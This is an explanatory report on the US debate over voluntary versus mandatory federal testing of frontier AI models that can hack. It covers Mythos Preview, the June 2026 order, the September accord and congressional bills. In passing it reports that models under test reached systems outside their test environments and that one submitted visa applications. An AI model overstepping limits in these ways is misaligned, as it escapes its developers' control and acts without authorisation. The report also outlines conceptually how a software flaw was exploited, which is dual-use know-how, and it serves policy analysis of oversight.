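# Voluntary or mandatory federal scrutiny of AI models that can hack: the US debate and its evidence

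## Models that can hack, and the forms federal scrutiny can take

During 2026, frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) became able to find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks with little human help. The United States government then had to decide how closely to examine such models before release, and whether companies should be allowed to refuse. Pre-deployment scrutiny is the examination of a model before its release by someone outside the team that developed it. It is voluntary if the developer may decline without legal penalty, and mandatory if the law requires the developer to take part. President Donald Trump's administration has so far preferred voluntary scrutiny, in an executive order of June 2026 and an accord with six companies that September. Others, including some of the president's supporters, want the law to require it.

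### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its developers never intended, such as crash or hand over control of the machine. An exploit is the input or code that does this. A patch is the corrected code, and it protects only the people who install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers don't know about, so no patch exists. An N-day is a vulnerability that is public but that many users have not yet patched.

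Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a good example in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security. Computers on the internet acknowledge the data they receive, and since 1998 OpenBSD has accepted acknowledgements that cover separate ranges of data, so that a sender need not repeat everything after a gap. The code checked that the end of each range was plausible. It did not check the start. An attacker could therefore send a start position about two billion places away from any real one. At that distance a 32-bit subtraction overflows, and the same number came out as both below one limit and above another. The system then deleted the only entry in a list, tried to attach a new entry to the one it had just deleted, and crashed. Anyone who could connect to the machine could do this, over and over.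 The flaw was 27 years old when a model from the AI company Anthropic found it, in a run that cost under $50. (The whole search took a thousand runs and a little under $20,000, and nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.)

Nothing in that account is useful only to an attacker. A maintainer writing the patch and an attacker trying to crash the machine both need to know exactly which check is missing. The research group Epoch AI explains in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that finding a flaw and building an exploit are different skills, and that an attacker needs both. Defenders also build exploits, to prove that a reported bug is real and to decide which bugs to fix first.

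Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic did not train their model to hack. They report that the ability came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching vulnerabilities. If that is right, developers cannot easily build a model that is excellent at programming but unable to hack, and a government worried about hacking has to examine general-purpose models.

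Who benefits therefore depends a good deal on timing. Carlini and colleagues compare language models to fuzzers, tools that feed a program millions of random inputs and watch for crashes. Security people once feared that fuzzers would arm attackers, which they did, but fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool. The researchers expect language models to follow the same path eventually, but they think attackers could come out ahead in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly. The case for giving defenders a head start rests on this argument, which came from a company that was about to offer them one.

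### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model one evening to find a way to take over a remote machine, and had a complete exploit by the next morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this skill at building exploits, more than the skill at finding bugs, as a main reason for the restricted release.

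Outsiders could check only part of this at the time. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic could not safely describe the rest. Instead, it published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let anyone confirm later that the company held a given finding on that date. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran its own trials. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the institute would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended one.

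Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a scheme that gave defenders access to the model instead of putting it on sale. Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, whose volunteers would otherwise have to handle many more bug reports without extra help. Its contractors checked the most severe findings before passing them to maintainers. The company promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned, and in the meantime to develop safeguards that would detect and block dangerous requests, so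 that it could eventually release models of this class widely. In October 2026 it moved Glasswing's members into an enlarged Cyber Verification Program, in which security professionals apply for one of three tiers of access.

Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called this a departure from how companies had previously released their proprietary frontier models. Anthropic talked to US officials about the model, but it alone made the decision and chose the partners, the terms and the length of the head start. A competitor with an equally capable model could have put it on sale the same week.

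The effect in Washington was quick. Earlier federal arguments about AI safety had covered bias, disinformation, biological weapons and loss of human control, with hacking as one item among many. Mythos Preview provided much more concrete evidence of danger, in the form of particular flaws that an engineer could confirm in software used by banks and hospitals. It also changed the purpose of early access, because a month's notice of a model that can break browsers gives people time to patch them, while officials can do little with early notice of a biased model beyond arguing about it.

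*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took on a large role in AI policy after Mythos, and how the White House had drafted an order on AI and cybersecurity by May. Under the draft, the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals-intelligence agency, would lead classified tests to decide which models were dangerous enough to review. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which can issue binding security directives to civilian federal agencies, would strengthen the security of the government's own networks. Trump called off the signing about three hours beforehand, after a call from his former AI adviser David Sacks, and the White House released a version of the order on 2 June.

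### Five forms of scrutiny

Sacks reportedly worried that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing regime. Listing the options in order of strictness helps in judging that worry and the opposite one, that a voluntary review is worthless.

| Form | Who decides | Who sees the results | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The developer chooses the tests and decides on release | The developer, and anyone it chooses to tell | No official has a request to enforce; outsiders can only criticise |
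| Voluntary government testing | The developer decides whether to hand over the model, and decides on release | The agency and the developer; the public sees what they publish | No legal penalty; the developer may release the model untested |
| Compulsory disclosure | The government sets what the developer must report; the developer decides on release | The government | The developer breaks the law by withholding the report, but needs no approval to release |
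| Compulsory testing without a veto | The government or an approved body runs the tests; the developer decides on release | The tester, the government and the developer | The developer breaks the law by refusing the test; a bad result does not block release |
| Licensing | The government decides on release | The licensing authority and the developer | The developer gets no licence and cannot lawfully release the model |

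Glasswing belongs in the top row, despite its generosity. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, carries out voluntary government testing by agreement with developers. A company that turns CAISI down faces no legal penalty, but it still has to deal with the government as a customer and as a controller of exports. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the administration temporarily used export controls in June 2026 to limit foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos/Fable system, after partners of the company flagged ways around the system's safeguards. Other developers have presumably noticed, although the move was not a punishment for refusing a test.

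Under compulsory disclosure, the government learns only what the developer has found out. Compulsory testing removes this limit. Without a veto, though, officials who get an alarming result can only warn the likely victims, start patching and pressure the company. This may be enough for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, since the developer can still restrict it later. It helps much less with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the parameters and nobody can recall the copies. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that days before the cancelled signing, the political strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 like-minded figures urged Trump to make testing mandatory.

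Unlike the four forms above it in the table, licensing keeps a model from being released until the government acts, so a slow or understaffed agency would delay it. This helps explain much of the industry's hostility to licensing, and why the May order's drafters took care to rule out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The disclaimer does not remove Sacks's fear, however. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, accept that a voluntary programme can become the template for a mandatory one. They also suggest that large companies may hesitate to use new models while unsure of the risks. If banks and power companies came to buy only models that the government had examined, developers would have little practical choice but to take part, even though the law would let them decline.

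### Federal policy before May 2026

The federal government had already tried several of these forms. In July 2023 President Joe Biden's White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to guard against risks, especially to biosecurity and cybersecurity. The text, held in the policy archive AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), also covers watermarks, bias and privacy. The Associated Press (2023) reported that it did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account, so outsiders had to work out whether the companies kept their word. Eight more companies signed in September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary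 Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a bridge to government action.

The White House issued *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to have the Commerce Department require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". This reporting duty gave the government no power to stop a release. The definition included models that could enable powerful cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, even if the developer had added safeguards against misuse. Since nobody had a settled way to measure such abilities, the order used computing power as a stand-in until Commerce could define something better, covering any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.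 Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's parameters and how they protected those parameters. They also had to report results from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, including results on discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits.

Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as one of 78 items in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). His administration gave its reason that July in a national strategy, listed in AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), writing that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The strategy still gave CAISI several tasks, including guidance for agencies on evaluating AI systems, and suggested that regulators explore using evaluations when applying existing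 law. In *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, lawyers at the firm Steptoe read its safety provisions as guidance, standards and voluntary evaluations, though they expected some new national security rules to follow.

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 (MeriTalk, *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from the name in June 2025, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). The renamed centre renegotiated both agreements and on 5 May 2026 announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs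 Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that houses CAISI. The centre was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after the federal government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI (Terrill 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*), but CAISI remains the more familiar name.

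### Compulsory and demanding are different things

In the federal record up to May 2026, voluntary scrutiny looks tougher than mandatory scrutiny, although people on both sides of the dispute tend to assume the reverse. Biden's reporting requirement was mandatory, but it did not involve government testing of models. Until NIST wrote its guidance, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on the listed subjects, so a company that had never tried to build exploits with its model would have had no such result to report. CAISI's voluntary testing goes much deeper. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see capabilities the safeguards might otherwise hide. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from across government can take part.

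How demanding a review is depends on how long before release the testers get the model, which version they get, what they try to do with it and how many testers there are. A demanding review takes up developers' time whether or not a statute requires it. Frazier and Rozenshtein say the May draft involved a 90-day window before release, and they cite an objection from Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, that companies had recently released six models in three months. An agency that cannot keep up with that pace will test models poorly even if review is mandatory.

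So people often use evidence about one question to answer the other. CAISI's 40 evaluations are reasonable evidence that voluntary testing need not be superficial, but they don't help with a developer that declines to sign. A refusal shows a gap in coverage, but it doesn't show that a mandatory test would have caught anything.

A mandate also would not settle whether the government publishes its findings. The recent CAISI evaluations that the Wilson Center lists as public all concern Chinese models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3). One was a joint assessment with UK AISI. The Wilson Center could not tell from the public record how agencies use the findings.

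Making a policy mandatory also does not guarantee that it will last. The 2023 reporting duty ended with one signature, while the voluntary testing agreements of 2024 survived a new president, a change of name and a renegotiation. The reporting duty would have been harder to remove if Congress had written it into statute.

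## What the voluntary federal arrangements of 2026 say

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks AI developers to voluntarily let federal officials test the models that are best at hacking before other outsiders get them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of six companies signed on 29 September, commits those companies to controls and audits inside their own businesses. The accord is closer to self-regulation, since a company could keep every promise in it without showing a model to an official.

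### The June order's procedure for frontier models

Section 3 of the White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA) 60 days to design a test of hacking ability and a procedure for using it. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention the department's testing centre, CAISI. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the consulting role was added after the May draft, which had left out the Commerce Secretary.

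The test is a classified benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare one model with another. The departments also had to choose a threshold, and a model whose cyber capabilities exceed it is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. (The wording leaves it slightly unclear whether the director sets the threshold, decides which models exceed it, or does both.)

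The government has decent reasons to keep such a test secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do badly on them, and foreign intelligence services would want a list of the attacks that most worry the NSA. But secrecy also prevents a company from predicting whether its model will exceed the threshold, and outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible. The order allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the agencies decide how much to share.

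A threshold based on hacking ability targets the risk more directly than the computing threshold in Biden's 2023 order, which would have covered a huge model that couldn't hack and missed a small one that could. But it is harder to apply, because a company can work out before training starts how much computing power it will use, while a model's hacking ability is unknown until someone tests it. The procedure therefore has to begin with the developer coming forward.

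A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days. The framework must protect the company's confidential information and intellectual property, and guard against intruders and disloyal insiders. Security matters greatly to developers because a copy of a hacking model with its safeguards removed would be valuable to thieves. The order itself gives companies no right to sue the government, so a company that suffered a leak would have to rely on a contract or another law.

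The developer and the government then jointly choose the trusted partners, organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure that get the model early so that they can fix their own systems. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic had chosen the partners alone. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that White House officials opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations. They cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

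Other companies have since adopted a partner stage. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how Google gave its new model first to a select group of cyber defenders. Joint selection is useful here because officials know which water utilities and banks matter most. It also lets officials decide which firms get a commercially valuable tool months before their competitors, and section 3 contains no criteria for the choice.

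Section 3 ends with a clause saying that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The clause limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies hold under other laws. Within weeks, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to put export controls on Anthropic's two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A Bloomberg story, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026), reports that Anthropic temporarily disabled access to both and eventually made changes to meet the administration's objections. For a while, the practical effect was much the same as if Anthropic had been refused a licence, although no one had refused it one under the June order.

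Lawyers and journalists have questioned how voluntary the order is. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls it "voluntary in form" but stresses the lasting machinery it creates. The Next Web argues that secret benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day preview amount to a gate that companies cannot publicly challenge. That seems too strong for a developer with no government business and no foreign customers, which could ignore the procedure, but few of the leading developers are in that position.

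### Thirty days before what?

The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". BGR described this correctly, but many news reports did not. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) wrote in Fortune that companies had up to 30 days to submit models before their public release. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) likewise described access up to 30 days before release.

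The difference can amount to months. If the government gets a model on 1 March, and the partners get it on 31 March and spend two months patching their systems, the public gets the model at the end of May. Officials then have about three months to prepare instead of one. The partner stage may well do more for security than the government's test, because the partners are the ones who can install the patches. This stage matters most before the release of an open-weight model.

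However, the order does not guarantee any of this time. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model for an afternoon would still meet the order's terms. The partner stage has no minimum length either. Section 3 also does not cover a developer that skips the partners and releases its model directly to the public, which would leave no date from which to count back the 30 days. The word "other" suggests that the drafters saw the government as the first trusted partner and assumed that more would follow.

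The May draft had allowed up to 90 days. BGR reports that some people in the industry had pushed for 14, so the final figure looks like a compromise.

### The order's defensive half

Early warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. Section 2 of the order, which has attracted much less attention than section 3, is about protecting the systems that a hacking model might attack. It directed the bodies responsible for military and national security systems to prioritise cyber defence, and CISA to issue binding directives to civilian agencies, with most deadlines set at 30 days. CISA also has to help state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. They are much less likely than Glasswing's launch partners to have security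 engineers who can use such a model.

The Treasury's job was to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, together with the NSA, CISA, the National Cyber Director, and whichever AI companies and infrastructure operators wished to join. It has several tasks:

- Coordinate the scanning of software, so that a dozen companies do not all search the same code while nobody looks at the rest.
- Find vulnerabilities and confirm that they are real.
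- Decide which repairs should come first, and help to distribute the patches.

These tasks address a bottleneck in patching. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had patched very few of the flaws the model had found, and similar models from other companies would lengthen the queue. But a central list of unpatched flaws is also an attractive target for thieves. The clearinghouse's members include the NSA, which collects foreign intelligence and may have its own uses for unpatched flaws, and Section 2 has no rule about such uses.

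The White House has also launched a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate AI-powered cyber defence. According to The Next Web, Gold Eagle finds vulnerabilities, while its companion, the testing framework, identifies the models that need review. Gold Eagle's work seems to overlap with the clearinghouse's.

The other defensive measures are smaller. Budget officials had to look for existing grant money for developers of AI tools that detect vulnerabilities, and personnel officials had to widen the hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists. Under section 4, the attorney general must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Of all the defensive measures, only the industry's part in the clearinghouse depends on developers' consent. If every AI company declined to take part in section 3, the government could still carry out most of section 2, though it would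 know less about what to prepare for.

### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The departments had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that a White House official said on 3 August that it "was complete by the deadline". CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the official gave no details about its contents. The next day White House staff went through the framework with companies. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it and that only participating companies would get the details. On 10 September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released it.

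Most of what outsiders know comes from the June order and from leaks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes tests of how well a model can attack other people's systems. Axios expected the framework to include rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property, as the order requires. Its sources said that the meeting had covered open-source models, but not what anyone had decided about them. It was also unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment, and the United Kingdom, whose own institute had tested Mythos Preview, did not reply.

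The list of participants is also uncertain. Forlini's sources said that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended the August meeting, and Bloomberg's sources said that Google planned to attend. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, which reproduces part of a news article, lists these six large companies as taking part in the process. But Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements after the meeting. Attending a meeting about a voluntary scheme is weak evidence that a company joined it, and joining is even weaker evidence that the company handed over a particular model.

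There is better evidence that companies were cooperating before the framework existed. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the company launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it that month. The companies seem to have disliked the lack of rules more than the testing. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI and Anthropic resented what they saw as inconsistent reviews and hoped the framework would make the reviews more predictable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to similar complaints by proposing an independent regulator for the industry.

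The secrecy drew the sharpest criticism. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called it "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, said the public cannot judge the quality of the benchmarks or the results, or even tell who helped write the framework.

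The June order requires secrecy only for the benchmark. It neither requires nor forbids publication of the framework, and the White House could describe the procedure (who tests, for how long, who sees the results, what happens after an alarming result) without revealing any of the benchmark's tasks. McGuire's and Ibrahim's objections are therefore stronger against keeping the procedure secret than against keeping the benchmark secret. The government also appears to have cut back on publishing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the administration carried out the order.

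### The September accord

The accord is a two-page public document formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Besides Trump, the signatories are Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX), Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign this one.

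Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives a detailed account of the text, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. This covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also makes sure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
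- **An internal checking team.** Its members confirm that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that someone fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone above and see that the company deals with what they find.

The accord's wording about models that hack follows recent incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments. The accord therefore addresses a danger that the June order largely leaves alone, that of a model breaking into other systems while its developer is testing it. A review shortly before release would come too late to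 prevent that.

Under the accord, auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. An auditor could therefore truthfully approve weak controls. The accord does not require auditors to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, or give them any power to delay a release. The company also chooses and presumably pays the auditor, an arrangement with a long and mixed record in other industries.

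The accord lacks several things one would expect in a regulation. It names nobody to enforce its promises and sets no penalty for breaking them. It gives the government no right to examine a model or read an audit. It also doesn't require the companies to publish their audits, although the signatories write that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology.

The administration presents the lack of compulsion as a virtue. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms less favorably: "Press ahead, project optimism and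 police yourselves". The signatories, however, accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law, and promised to carry them out in the meantime.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, gave the accord qualified support. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but warns that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. This view has some merit, because companies can add an audit team much faster than Congress can pass a law, and they can revise their methods as models change. McGuire and Ibrahim were criticising the August framework, not the accord, and McGuire's complaint about secret rules does not apply to a document that the president posted on social media. Ibrahim's criticism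 applies in part, because the public could judge an unpublished audit no better than a classified test.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the December deadlines

The accord included no dates. The job of following it up went to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson as vice chairs. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October. This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology.

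*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Michael, an undersecretary in the Department of War, is to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The task force also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". According to the White House, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

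Even so, the task force sounded rather like a regulator. After a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force responded by telling all AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate late reports, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". The accord provides no sanction for these failures, so any consequence would have to come from powers that agencies already hold, as it did with the export controls in June.

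On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and they agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company has promised | Layer of the accord |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Internal checking team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | External auditor |
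| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance | Board committee |

The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the December roadmaps are to cover cybersecurity and biosecurity. The companies must also publish a process for stopping their models from getting into systems in unexpected ways.

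These dates are a real improvement on the September text because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. They are much less useful for checking whether the auditor has found anything, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each board committee aims to hold its first meeting by the day the minimum standards are due, perhaps a month after the auditor arrives, so the directors will probably be reviewing plans, with little evidence yet about whether the controls work. The promises also remain voluntary, so a company that misses a date faces embarrassment and the task force's displeasure.

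### How many models can the government test at once?

A testing scheme also needs enough testers. Neil Chilson's objection to the May draft was that companies had recently released six models in three months, while the government wanted 90 days with each. The arithmetic is simple. The average number of models under review equals the number arriving each month multiplied by the number of months each review takes. Six models in three months is two a month, so:

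- a 90-day review means about 2 × 3 = 6 models under review at once;
- a 30-day review means about 2 × 1 = 2;
- a 14-day review means about 2 × 0.5 = 1.

These figures are averages, and releases tend to cluster. GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, and Google announced its 3.5 Flash Cyber model on 21 July. If each had gone through a full 30-day review ending on those dates, the reviews would have overlapped for 18 days. But not every new model will exceed the NSA's threshold. If half do, the numbers above fall by half, though someone would still have to run the benchmark on every model.

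Cutting the review from 90 days to 30 left the same amount of labour available for each model, because testers still have to finish two reviews a month. An agency with 30 testers, for example, could put 15 people on each of two models for one month, or five people on each of six models for three months. Either way, each model gets 15 person-months. The shorter review spares the developer two months of waiting, but it leaves testers less calendar time for slow work such as repeating a long simulated attack or checking whether the developer's fixes hold. Giving each model more attention would require more testers, better tools or fewer models.

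The order does little to supply them. It sets aside no money for testing and makes everything "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the agencies must work within the budgets that Congress gives them. The wider hiring routes may help eventually. The NSA's budget and staffing are classified, so CAISI's output is the best public measure of testing capacity. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, about 20 months after its first agreements with developers. That is roughly two a month, about the rate at which Chilson's six models appeared. But not all of the 40 were thorough reviews of unreleased models, so CAISI's rate for such reviews was lower.

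Computing power could run short as well. Anthropic's search of a single operating system, OpenBSD, was costly, and a serious test would cover many targets. A fixed benchmark reduces labour because staff can run the same tasks on every model, but people still have to work out whether a poor score reflects a weak model or a badly designed test.

Under the June order, a shortage of testers does not hold developers up past the thirtieth day. If the NSA has not finished by then, the developer can still give the model to its partners. Under licensing, companies waiting in the queue would have a strong reason to lobby for a bigger testing budget.

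## Proposals for mandatory scrutiny, and the legal powers that exist

Since 2025 members of Congress have introduced several bills that would require developers to submit frontier models to federal scrutiny, but none has passed. The bills vary widely. One would give the NSA three weeks' access to a model but no authority over its release, while another would bar companies from releasing models unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The executive branch already has some power to compel developers, which it used in June 2026, and California and the European Union have binding laws.

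### Senator Warner's two bills

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed the Secure AI Act in July 2026. The law firm briefing *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (King & Spalding, 2026) explains how it would work. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, including its parameters and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. The NSA would then send the developer nonbinding guidance. A developer that refused access would get a warning and seven days to comply, then a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available.

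Over a year, that minimum fine adds up to $36.5 million, about a third of the usage credits Anthropic promised for Project Glasswing. A large developer in a hurry might pay it rather than comply, unless the courts imposed fines well above the minimum.

The bill text from Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) defines a frontier model by its capabilities, as any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The words about modification matter for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards or train it further. Those words are also very broad, and a new board at NIST would have to write tests to narrow them.

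The developer could release its model on the 22nd day even if the NSA had not finished. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the same criticism of a different plan, which would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model but would not let it block any. The paper argues that such a requirement is only as strong as the agency's staff and tools.

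Warner's second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, is tougher. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), it would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to write safety plans and give the board access at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

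An official who found weak safeguards could only advise the company to improve them under the July bill, but could cite a binding standard under the September bill. The longer window would also leave the board with more models to review at once, about three at any time if two were released each month.

### The Kill Switch and Risk Evaluation bills

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has backed an AI Kill Switch bill in the Senate. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a House bill of the same name. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, describes two main provisions. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so if a system could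 cause catastrophic harm.

This power applies to models already in use, so it gives defenders no head start. Shutting down a hacking model also does nothing about exploits already written with it, and no developer can shut down an open-weight model running on someone else's computers. Shutting down a model on the developer's own servers seems technically easy. Anthropic disabled two models for every user in June in response to an export-control order. The House bill would mainly supply clear legal authority to order a shutdown.

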